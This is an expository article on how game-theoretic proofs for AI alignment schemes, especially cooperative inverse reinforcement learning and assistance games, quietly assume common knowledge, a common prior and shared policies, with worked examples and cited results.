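# Hidden common-knowledge assumptions in formal arguments for AI alignment schemes

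## What common knowledge is and how proofs about games use it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Most of it rests on experiment, but a few proposals come with proofs. In these proofs, a person and an AI system are usually players in a mathematical game. Each player has a set of moves, receives a payoff that depends on everyone's moves, and may see things that the other does not. The scheme's guarantee is the conclusion proved about this game, for example that the AI lets the person switch it off, or that an AI giving honest answers wins a debate.

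A guarantee proved about a game often depends on what the players know about each other's goals, expectations and future actions, and on whether each knows that the others know these things. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when every player knows it, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the concept in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). Alignment researchers who use game theory also adopt its assumptions about knowledge, which tend to appear in the description of the game rather than in the statement of the theorem, where a reader would look for them.

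### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it. For example, every student in a class may know that the teacher will be late while thinking that no one else knows. The fact is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on. If one student says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge, because each student hears the remark and sees the others hear it.

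The difference can change what people should do even when nobody learns anything new about the world. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, explains this with an old puzzle about muddy children. In its smallest version, two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their teacher asks them to stand if they know their own forehead is muddy. Neither stands, however often the teacher asks. Then the teacher announces that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, which both could already see. The teacher asks again and neither stands. When the teacher asks once more, both stand.

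Each child has reasoned as follows: if my forehead were clean, the other child would have seen that, and since she had heard that at least one of us is muddy, she would have stood up the first time. She stayed down, so my forehead is muddy. Without the announcement, this argument fails. The first child knows there is mud because she sees it on the second, but her own forehead might be clean, in which case the second child would see no mud and would not know there was any. With a hundred muddy children the argument takes a hundred rounds, although every child can see ninety-nine muddy foreheads from the start.

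### Aumann's partitions

An endless list of "everyone knows that everyone knows" is awkward to use in a proof. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, replaced it with a single test. Let Ω be a set of states, each a full description of one way things might be. Person i has a partition of Ω, that is, a division of it into cells that do not overlap. When the true state is ω, person i learns only which cell contains it; write Pᵢ(ω) for that cell. An event E is a set of states, and person i knows E at ω when every state in Pᵢ(ω) belongs to E:

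Kᵢ(E) = {ω : Pᵢ(ω) ⊆ E}.

For two people, E is mutual knowledge at the states in K(E) = K₁(E) ∩ K₂(E). E is common knowledge at the states that lie in K(E), K(K(E)), and every set obtained by applying K again.

A state ω′ is reachable from ω if one can get from ω to ω′ in steps that each stay inside one cell of either person's partition. By Aumann's test, E is common knowledge at ω exactly when it contains every state reachable from ω. These reachable states form a cell of the meet, the finest partition that is at least as coarse as both people's partitions. Person 1 knows at ω that person 2 knows E exactly when E contains all of person 2's cells that overlap P₁(ω), and each further "knows that" requires E to contain the states reachable in one more step.

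The two children need four states. Write C for clean and M for muddy, with the first child's forehead first.

| | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| First child's cells | {CC, MC}, {CM, MM} | {CC}, {MC}, {CM, MM} |
| Second child's cells | {CC, CM}, {MC, MM} | {CC}, {CM}, {MC, MM} |
| Cells of the meet | {CC, CM, MC, MM} | {CC}, {CM, MC, MM} |

Let E be the event that at least one child is muddy, so E = {CM, MC, MM}, and let the true state be MM. Before the announcement, the first child's cell is {CM, MM} and the second's is {MC, MM}. Both cells lie inside E, so both children know E. But the first child cannot exclude CM, and at CM the second child could not exclude CC. This chain leads from MM to CC, which lies outside E, so E is not common knowledge. The announcement makes E common knowledge by ruling out CC, since the teacher could not truthfully have made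 it in that state. When nobody stands at the next request, the children can also rule out CM and MC, which leaves only MM.

In Aumann's own example, two people estimate the probability of an event. Four states α, β, γ and δ are equally likely, and the event is {α, δ}. The first person can tell only whether the state is in {α, β} or {γ, δ}; the second can tell only whether it is in {α, β, γ} or {δ}. The true state is α, so the first person's estimate is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3. Each knows the other's estimate. But the second person cannot rule out γ, and at γ the first would not know whether the second's estimate was 1/3 or 1. The estimates are therefore mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, so they can differ. Aumann proved that they would have to be equal if they were common knowledge.

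Aumann points out that the model also assumes that both people's partitions are common knowledge. He argues that this assumption loses no generality, since a full description of a state includes how each person gets information. His argument depends on the list of states being complete. If a modeller leaves out the states in which an AI has read the operator's mail, then in the model both the AI and the operator are certain that it has not.

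In Aumann's model, no one can know something false. Many later authors let "know" mean "assign probability 1", which allows two parties to be certain of the same false thing and certain of each other's certainty. Common knowledge is hard to achieve without a public event. Messages over an unreliable line never produce it, as the e-mail game shows, so theorists have studied a weaker condition called common p-belief, which replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p".

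### Rules, priors and policies

The phrase "common knowledge of the game" can cover three different things. The first is the rules, meaning which moves each side has, what the payoffs are and what each side can observe. The second is the priors, the probabilities each side starts with before it sees any private evidence. The third is the players' policies, which game theorists call strategies. A policy specifies what a player does in every situation it can meet.

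Knowing the rules of a game leaves much unknown about the players' policies, even when every player is rational, meaning that they maximise expected payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with the game of Chicken, whose moves are renamed here. Lizzi and Joanna each choose to yield or to insist. Lizzi's payoff is listed first.

| | Joanna yields | Joanna insists |
|---|---|---|
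| Lizzi yields | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Lizzi insists | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that the payoffs and both players' rationality are common knowledge. Let a be the probability Lizzi assigns to Joanna yielding. Yielding is then worth 3a + 2(1 − a) = a + 2 to Lizzi, and insisting is worth 4a, so she insists if a is greater than 2/3. The same calculation applies to Joanna. If each thinks the other will yield with probability greater than 2/3, both insist and both get 0. Each was wrong about what the other would do, but not about the rules or the other's rationality, and nothing in the rules could have corrected the error. Policies that are compatible with common knowledge of payoffs and rationality are called rationalizable. In Chicken, yielding and insisting are both rationalizable for each player, so all four outcomes are possible.

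### Harsanyi's common prior

In Chicken, the players at least know each other's payoffs. When players do not, player 1's choice depends on what she thinks player 2 wants, on what she thinks player 2 thinks she wants, and so on without end. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) introduced a way to avoid this regress that nearly all later work has followed.

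He first reduced every gap in a player's knowledge of the rules to a gap about payoffs. Not knowing whether an opponent has a certain move, for instance, amounts to not knowing whether that move would cost the opponent so much that he would never make it. Then he gathered everything private about player i, including payoffs and beliefs, into one variable cᵢ, the player's type. He imagined a lottery at the start of the game that draws all the types together from one probability distribution R*. Each player sees only her own type, and every player knows R*. Two firms competing on price, each ignorant of the other's costs, become two firms drawn from populations of possible firms whose make-up both of them know. The regress is gone, because a player's beliefs about the others now follow by ordinary conditioning:

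player i's belief about the others' types = R*(the others' types | cᵢ).

R*, the common prior, exists only if one distribution can generate every player's beliefs in this way, a condition Harsanyi called consistency. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, he showed that such a distribution is essentially unique when it exists, and recommended using consistent models unless there are special reasons against them.

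Using R* therefore assumes both that it exists and that the players know it. Harsanyi built the lottery game from one player's standpoint and claimed only that it was equivalent to the real situation for that player. Another player might consider different types and assign them different probabilities. When the designer of an alignment scheme writes down R*, it is the designer's distribution, and a further argument is needed to show that the person and the AI in the scheme both hold it.

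Two people can have a common prior without common knowledge, or the reverse. In Aumann's four-state example, the two people have the same prior, 1/4 on each state, but their estimates are not common knowledge. Now suppose two people have seen no tosses of a coin. One says aloud that it will land heads with probability 0.6, the other says 0.4, and each trusts the other to be sincere. Their beliefs are then common knowledge, but they have no common prior, because with the same prior and no evidence they would have given the same number.

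One argument for assuming a common prior, which Aumann attributes to Harsanyi, is that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Critics reply that this restates the assumption rather than supporting it. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that tastes are personal but resist the idea that probabilities are too. Hanson (2001), in *Why Common Priors*, argues that two people must share a prior if both believe that the process that produced their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's prior.

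A person and an AI are unlikely to meet Hanson's condition. The person's starting beliefs come from evolution and upbringing, the AI's come from a training procedure and a body of data, and nobody supposes that either process could just as easily have produced the other's beliefs. A designer could still try to make the AI's prior match the person's, but would then need evidence that the two match. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* sets out to show that, contrary to what is sometimes said, some results hold without a common prior.

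### What each solution concept asks the players to know

A solution concept is a criterion for selecting which policies count as the outcome of a game. Four appear in alignment proofs, and they require very different assumptions.

A dominant strategy is a policy that is best whatever the other players do. Strategy sᵢ is dominant if uᵢ(sᵢ, t) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, t) for every alternative sᵢ′ and every combination t of the others' policies, where uᵢ is player i's payoff. Some games, such as Chicken, have no dominant strategy. To find one where it exists, a player needs to know her own moves and payoffs but nothing about anyone else's beliefs. Someone who wants to rely on her choosing it has to know her payoffs and know that she maximises them.

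A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing her own while the others keep theirs. In Chicken, "Lizzi insists, Joanna yields" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Whether a pair of policies is an equilibrium does not depend on what anyone knows or believes. But explaining why players would reach an equilibrium long seemed to require that the equilibrium be common knowledge.

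*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) showed that if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Common knowledge is not needed, because no player has to know that the others know these things. In one of the paper's examples, Rowena and Colin make equilibrium choices and each knows the other's choice, but Rowena does not know that Colin knows hers. She gives probability 1/2 to his being unsure and thinking there is an even chance that she will choose something else.

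Usually a player has only a conjecture about the other, a probability for each move the other might make. For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger proved that if the payoffs, the players' rationality and both conjectures are mutual knowledge, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Mutual knowledge requires only that each player know these things, not that each know the other knows them. Colin knows that Rowena is rational, what her payoffs are and what she expects of him, so any move he thinks she might make must be a best reply to what she expects. The same is true of Rowena's conjecture about Colin. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, which is what equilibrium means here.

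With three or more players, mutual knowledge of the conjectures is not enough for the theorem. The players must have a common prior and the conjectures must be common knowledge, though mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality still suffices. The following example shows how the theorem can fail without a common prior. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wants to match and Colin wants not to, and each thinks the other is equally likely to show either. A third player, Matt, can take a safe payoff of 2 or bet that they match, which pays 3 if they do and nothing if they don't. Matt believes they will match with probability 3/4, so he values the bet at 9/4 and takes it. Everyone is rational, and the game, everyone's rationality and everyone's conjectures are all common knowledge. But if Rowena and Colin choose independently and evenly, they match half the time and the bet is worth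 only 3/2, so Matt does not bet in any Nash equilibrium. He believes their choices are correlated, while neither of them does, and no common prior could produce both views. The theorem can also fail when the players have a common prior but the conjectures are mutual knowledge only to a finite depth. Aumann and Brandenburger give counterexamples for any such depth.

An alignment scheme with one person and one AI falls under the two-player theorem, so equilibrium doesn't require common knowledge. It does require each side to know the other's conjectures, which is already a strong assumption. If a second AI joins and the person also makes choices, there are three players and the stronger conditions apply. Aumann and Brandenburger also retracted a claim each had made in earlier work, that the model itself must be common knowledge. Aumann had written in 1987 that the analysis would otherwise be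 incoherent. By 1995 both thought that nothing about the real world had to be common knowledge for the analysis to make sense. A proof that states that the game is common knowledge may therefore depend on that assumption or not need it at all.

Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players can reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little. Training may also lead an AI to a best reply against a partner it has met many times, without any reasoning about what the partner knows. The guarantee would then depend on the partner acting the same way after training.

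A Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of Harsanyi's lottery game. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes the players as if someone had drawn them at random from populations with commonly known proportions of types. A policy now assigns a move to each type the player might be, and each type's move has to maximise expected payoff under R*(the others' types | cᵢ). Players need not know each other's types. They do need R*, and they need the other side's whole policy, including what types that are not present would have done. Anyone who watches a move and infers the type behind it uses both, through Bayes' rule:

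P(type | move) ∝ R*(type) × P(move | type).

An error in either factor directly affects the inference. This concept has the most requirements of the four, since it requires rules, priors and policies.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader first fixes a policy x, and the follower sees x and responds. The leader picks x to maximise u(x, b(x)), where u is the leader's payoff and b(x) is the follower's best reply. The follower needs to know its own payoffs and the leader's policy. The leader needs to know the follower's payoffs and that the follower will act on them. If Lizzi commits to insisting in Chicken and Joanna sees this, Joanna yields and Lizzi gets 4. If Joanna misses the commitment, both may insist and get 0.

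The player who moves first can also misjudge the other player. In a story of David Hume's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Fiona must decide whether to help Alan with his harvest before he decides whether to help with hers. She refuses because she knows that Alan is rational, that he knows the payoffs, and that he gains nothing by returning her help once he has it. If she is wrong about what Alan wants, both may lose a harvest needlessly. A two-move game requires little more knowledge than this. In a game of four alternating moves, the same backward reasoning works only if the players have three levels of mutual knowledge of the game and two levels of mutual knowledge of their rationality, and the first mover must know still more. An alignment scheme that relies on reasoning back from the last of many rounds can therefore require many such assumptions about knowledge,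 even if its theorem doesn't mention them.

We can ask three questions about any alignment scheme that comes with a proof. Which rules, priors or policies must the person and the AI share, and how many levels of "each knows that the other knows" does the proof require? Which step of the proof uses this assumption? What can we still prove without it?

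## Assistance games: a shared prior and a shared reading of human actions

In an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what earns it. Neither has any reason to deceive the other, so the usual worry about an AI with its own goals does not arise inside the game. Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that such games could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. The robot has to infer the goal from the human's actions. Its conclusion depends on which goals it thought likely beforehand and on how it thinks a person with each goal would behave. If the human wants the robot to understand her, she has to know both its prior beliefs about her goal and how it interprets her actions.

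### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game as a tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of world states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot. T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the next state is s′. Θ is the set of possible goals, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward when the goal is θ, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. P₀(s₀, θ) is a probability distribution over starting states and goals.

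A draw from P₀ fixes the starting state and the goal. The human sees both and the robot sees only the state. At each step both see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The human's policy πᴴ maps the history and θ to an action, while the robot's policy πᴿ has only the history to go on. The value of a pair of policies is

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ], with (s₀, θ) drawn from P₀.

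An assistance game is Harsanyi's lottery game with only one player's type hidden. The human's type is θ, the robot has a single possible type, and P₀ is the common prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, in half a sentence, that both actors know a prior distribution over possible reward functions. The human must also know her own goal from the start, which excludes people who are still finding out what they like. The off-switch game is a small assistance game.

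### From two players to one planner

Planning for two players who see different things is very hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game is easier, because it reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that the human and the robot both see, but not θ. Each step then runs as follows:

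1. The coordinator holds a belief b(θ) about the goal, which at the start is P₀ given the starting state.
2. It gives the robot an action, and it gives the human a rule δ that assigns an action to every possible goal.
3. The human looks up her own goal in the rule and takes the action aᴴ = δ(θ).
4. The coordinator sees aᴴ, sets the probability of every goal with δ(θ) ≠ aᴴ to zero, and rescales the rest.

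The coordinator's problem has |S| · |Θ| hidden states. For every pair of policies in the game, there is a coordinator policy that earns the same reward, so solving the coordinator's problem gives an optimal pair. It also follows that some optimal pair depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

This theorem holds whatever the players know or believe. They need knowledge only when they have to carry out the optimal plan without a coordinator. The robot must then do the fourth step itself, starting from P₀, so it must know P₀. It keeps only the goals for which δ(θ) = aᴴ, so it must also know the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had other goals. The human's rule changes with the robot's current belief, so she must know that belief too. She can compute it only if she knows which prior the robot started from and how it has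 interpreted her actions so far. If she assumes the wrong prior, she will apply one rule while the robot interprets her actions by another, even though both are following the same optimal plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair of policies as the best the human and robot can do "if they can coordinate perfectly before H observes θ", and they call programming both actors to follow a set coordination policy "clearly infeasible in reality". They also leave the case where several pairs are equally good to later work. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee and can tell a robot which by switching on a red or a green light. Red for tea works exactly as well as green for tea, and a coordinator would pick one. If the human uses one code and the robot reads by the other, she gets the wrong drink every time. Sharing the rules and the prior does not help, because neither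 makes one code better than the other.

Even if the human and the robot met Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for equilibrium, the equilibrium might be a poor one. *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, a technical note from a workshop on specifying preferences, gives conditions under which players in such a game reach an approximate equilibrium. It describes the conditions as "arguably very strong" and raises the question of how to ensure that the equilibrium is efficient.

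The reduction also takes a lot of computation. Each of the coordinator's moves includes a rule that assigns a human action to every goal, and with 10 goals and 5 human actions there are 5¹⁰ such rules, nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor without losing optimality by using the human's full information. The method also lets the designer drop the assumption that the human is rational. But full information includes the robot's belief, so the method still depends on a human who can track that belief.

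### Why people should not act as if alone

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method of inferring a person's goal from her behaviour, assumes that she acts as she would if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that a person who wants good help should often act differently. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1.

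If θ is 0.49, the human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, she earns 1 and the robot makes 50 of each, so she gives up 0.02 but the total rises by more than 4, to 51. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better than two staples when 92(1 − θ) < 51, or θ > 41/92. By symmetry, θ must also be below 51/92 for one of each to be the best choice.

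In this example, the robot does not need to know that the human is teaching it. When it sees two staples, its average estimate of θ is 0.25 if it thinks she is acting as if alone, and about 0.22 if it thinks she is teaching. It makes 90 staples in either case. The human does need to know how the robot will interpret her action.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two ways of acting in a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A simulated human who chose her path to teach the robot did better on every measure than one who only pursued reward. She knew the robot's learning algorithm, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the positions of the features that determined reward as common knowledge. How well she could teach also depended on how close to optimal the robot expected her to be. The robot did best when it expected her to be somewhat noisy,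 because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot tell apart the many goals that share the same best path.

### Literal and pedagogic readings

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. In its opening example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. A literal human simply pursues her goal, so if grass is allowed she is equally likely to take either route. A pedagogic human chooses actions that inform the robot, so if grass is allowed she always walks on it. If the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement, its conclusion depends on which kind of human it assumes. A literal robot, which assumes a literal human, raises its probability that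 grass is forbidden to 2/3, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes a pedagogic human, becomes certain of it. If the person was literal, her choice doesn't justify that certainty.

To compare the possible pairings, let U(H, R) be the shared expected payoff when the human uses policy H and the robot uses R. H₀ is the literal human, and the literal robot R₀ is the best response to H₀. The pedagogic human H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does; she need not be optimal. The pedagogic robot R₁ is the best response to H₁. Milli and Dragan proved that in every game with a shared payoff

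U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

So a pedagogic robot does best if the human is pedagogic and worst if she is literal. A designer who wants to limit the damage and cannot tell which kind of human the robot will meet should choose the literal robot. The proof allows the robot to be wrong about the human's policy but not about the prior. U averages over goals using one distribution, and steps 1 and 3 fail unless the robot's best responses use the same one.

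Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each person moved through a grid of tiles in three colours towards a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points. Half the participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a second person, the learner, would watch their path, and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robot had to guess which of the eight possible reward functions was true.

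As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, though not significantly. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of these people. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still above the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

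A more accurate model of people made no difference when they tried it. They also proved that a model can be better at predicting actions but worse for inferring goals. Suppose an ambiguous action occurs in three of nine observations, once from a person with goal 1 and twice from people with goal 2. The model that best fits all nine actions treats the ambiguous action as equally likely under either goal, so the action gives no information about the goal. A model that exaggerates how often people with goal 2 take this action fits the data less well but correctly favors goal 2 when the action occurs.

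### The ceiling on a literal robot's belief

Seven years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argued for the opposite choice in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), using a game in which a human and a robot build a small shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain. The human places one, and the robot, having seen this, places the other. The shape is either W, with both remaining blocks at the side, or L, with one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

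| | Robot places at the side | Robot places on top |
|---|---|---|
| Human places at the side | W: 2, L: 0 | W: 0, L: 2 |
| Human places on top | W: 0, L: 2 | W: −2, L: 0 |

A literal human who wants W places her block at the side. If she wants L, both moves are equally good and she picks either with probability 1/2. Let b be the robot's prior probability of W. After it sees a side move, Bayes' rule gives a literal robot the belief

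P(W | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. The robot already assumes that the human is perfectly rational, so assuming more rationality cannot raise the belief. Ceilings arise whenever a move that is best for one goal is also among the best for another. If k moves are best for the true goal, and all of them are among the m moves that are best for its rival, the belief stops at mb/(mb + k(1 − b)).

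After a side move, a second side move is worth 2p to the robot, where p is its belief in W, and a top move is worth 2(1 − p). The robot helps build W only if p is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is below 1/3, a human who wants W cannot get it, because whether she places her block at the side or on top, the robot puts the last one in the other position and produces L. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that nothing the human does within the game can correct it.

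Their remedy is a pedagogic robot, which they call pragmatic. It imagines a human who anticipates a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Let x be the probability that this imagined robot answers a side move with a side move, and y the probability that it answers a top move with a top move. To a human who wants W, a side move is worth 2x and a top move −2y, so she plays side. To a human who wants L, a side move is worth 2(1 − x) and a top move 2(1 − y), so she plays top if y is smaller than x. This condition holds because a top move leaves the literal robot certain of L, and the robot makes fewer mistakes when it is certain. A side move therefore means W and a top move means L. The pragmatic robot expects this code, so it becomes certain of W after a side move, for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

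The argument depends on these mistakes. If b is below 1/3 and the literal robot never errs, x and y are both zero, so the human's two moves are equally good for either goal and she has no reason to prefer the informative one. The code works only if the human thinks a literal robot would occasionally err, she acts on even a tiny difference in value, and the robot knows that she reasons this way. The difference shrinks exponentially as the imagined robot becomes more reliable, so the human's sensitivity must grow faster than the difference shrinks. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest seeing the code as a focal point, a solution people settle on because it stands out, as noon does for a meeting with no agreed time.

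They proved that one such round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in any game where each goal has best signals that no other goal shares and the human loses no reward by signalling. The block game meets both conditions, but the office-supplies game fails the second because a human with θ = 0.49 gives up some reward to send her signal.

### The four pairings in numbers

We calculated the remaining figures for the block game ourselves from the rewards above. Let b be 0.25. After a side move, the literal robot's belief in W is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, so it places its block on top. After a top move, it is certain of L and places its block at the side. The pedagogic robot places its block at the side in both cases because it interprets a side move as W and a top move as L. The table gives the probability that each pair builds the right shape.

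| Human | Robot | If she wants W | If she wants L | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

This order matches the one Milli and Dragan proved. The literal human and the literal robot are also in a Nash equilibrium. The robot responds optimally to her, and she gains nothing by changing her moves, because this robot builds L whatever she does. Even if the rules, the prior and both policies were common knowledge, neither would have a reason to change policy alone. They would have to change together to move from an outcome worth 1.5 on average to one worth 2.

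From the table, if a fraction q of people are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot is right with probability q + 0.625(1 − q), compared with 0.75 for the literal robot. The pedagogic robot is better once q exceeds 1/3, so a designer who cares about the average rather than the worst case can choose it even if most people are literal.

Suppose that the human is pedagogic, wants W and faces the literal robot, but wrongly thinks its prior is 0.5. She calculates that a side move will raise the robot's belief to 2/3 and that it will then finish W. After she makes the move, the belief rises only to 0.4, and the robot finishes L. She was right about the rules and about how the robot draws conclusions, so her only mistake was about its prior. No other move would have given her W, but if she had known the true prior, she would have had a reason to stop the robot or to tell it the goal in some other way.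 The same mistake does no harm with the pedagogic robot, because that robot's code is the same for every prior.

The robot's prior can also be wrong about people. Suppose the robot still has b = 0.25 but half of all people want W. The literal robot always builds L, so it is right half the time with either kind of human. The pedagogic robot is right with probability 0.75 when the human is literal and 1 when she is pedagogic. The pairing of a literal human with a pedagogic robot, which Milli and Dragan ranked last, now does better than both pairings with a literal robot. Their theorem is still correct, but the literal robot is no longer the best response to the literal human because it acts on the wrong prior.

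This supports the reply that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make to Milli and Dragan. They argue that a robot that expects deliberate signals responds more strongly to the human's actions, and so leaves her more control over the outcome even if its model of her is wrong. In the block game, a human can get either shape with the pedagogic robot, but only L with the literal robot if the prior is low. But she has this control only if she knows the code. A literal human who wants L plays side half the time and gets W. The pedagogic robot is easy to steer here because it always places its block at the side and so never undoes the human's choice. A robot with no model of people would be just as good if it did the same, so the example is weak evidence about pedagogic robots in general.

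### Learning to understand each other through repeated play

A human and an assistant that do not know each other's policies at the start might learn them. Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi (2026) studied a game that the two play for T rounds in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round, the human sees a state hidden from the assistant, and the assistant sees only the human's action. Regret is how far the pair's total reward falls short of that of the best joint policy in hindsight.

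They gave separate algorithms for the human and the assistant that earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the benchmark, minus a loss that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). They also proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction of the benchmark is computationally intractable. If the two players share a random string, the total loss grows only as about T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss per round after 10,000 rounds is then 0.01 instead of 0.1.

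These algorithms replace prior knowledge of the other side's policy with experience, but some of what has to be shared remains. Both players must still be maximising the same reward, and the human must follow the algorithm written for her. The assistant has more freedom, since the result allows it any learning rule whose own regret per round goes to zero. The shared random string, which gives the faster rate, is one more thing that both sides must have in advance.

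### A belief about how people respond

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) avoids the question of which equilibrium the players reach by giving the robot a policy-conditioned belief B. For each robot policy πᴿ, B(πᴿ) is a probability distribution over the policies the human might respond with. The robot chooses πᴿ to maximise the average of J(πᴴ, πᴿ), with πᴴ drawn from B(πᴿ), which makes it a Stackelberg leader. The human doesn't have to be rational or know P₀, and she can misunderstand the robot completely, as long as B describes her resulting behaviour correctly.

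The robot, or its designer, therefore needs a correct B and a correct prior over goals. The human's beliefs about the robot matter only through B. In the block game, B would have to include that some people think the robot's prior is 0.5. If people learn how the robot works and change their behaviour, B must include that change.

The simplest choice is a B that gives the same human policy whatever the robot does. Finding the robot's best response is then a POMDP, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved a large one in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the player can see the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong change subtracts 1.

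An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned early in training that most of its changes were wrong and ended up building almost nothing. So Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next action separately, and used a search algorithm to plan with these predictions. Working with a simulated human that imitated real players, this assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

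*AssistanceZero* next tested how much the result depended on the simulated human used in training. Of the eight simulated humans, two, trained with PPO and with the game-playing algorithm AlphaZero, aimed only to build the house efficiently. Three imitated recordings of five real players, and three used piKL, which combines imitation with planning. The researchers trained one assistant with each simulated human, then tested every assistant with all eight for 100 games per pairing. The table gives the average number of building actions the simulated human needed in some of these pairings. "Combined" means the imitation used recordings of people playing both alone and with a human assistant.

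| Simulated human in the test | Alone | Assistant trained with PPO human | Assistant trained with AlphaZero human | Assistant trained with combined imitation | Assistant trained with combined piKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 389 | 401 | 434 | 529 | 450 |
| AlphaZero | 519 | 368 | 346 | 357 | 352 |
| Combined imitation | 200 | 191 | 192 | 166 | 159 |
| Combined piKL | 250 | 230 | 215 | 204 | 183 |

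The combined piKL human, which built about as fast as real people, saved 67 actions with the assistant trained for it but only 20 with the one trained for the PPO human. A wrong model of the human removed most of the benefit. The PPO human needed 389 actions alone and more with every assistant, up to 537 with one trained on imitations of people playing by themselves. Even the assistant trained with the PPO human raised the count to 401, so a mismatch between training and test cannot explain all of the failures. Training finds only an approximate best response, and the PPO human was fast enough alone that there was little to gain.

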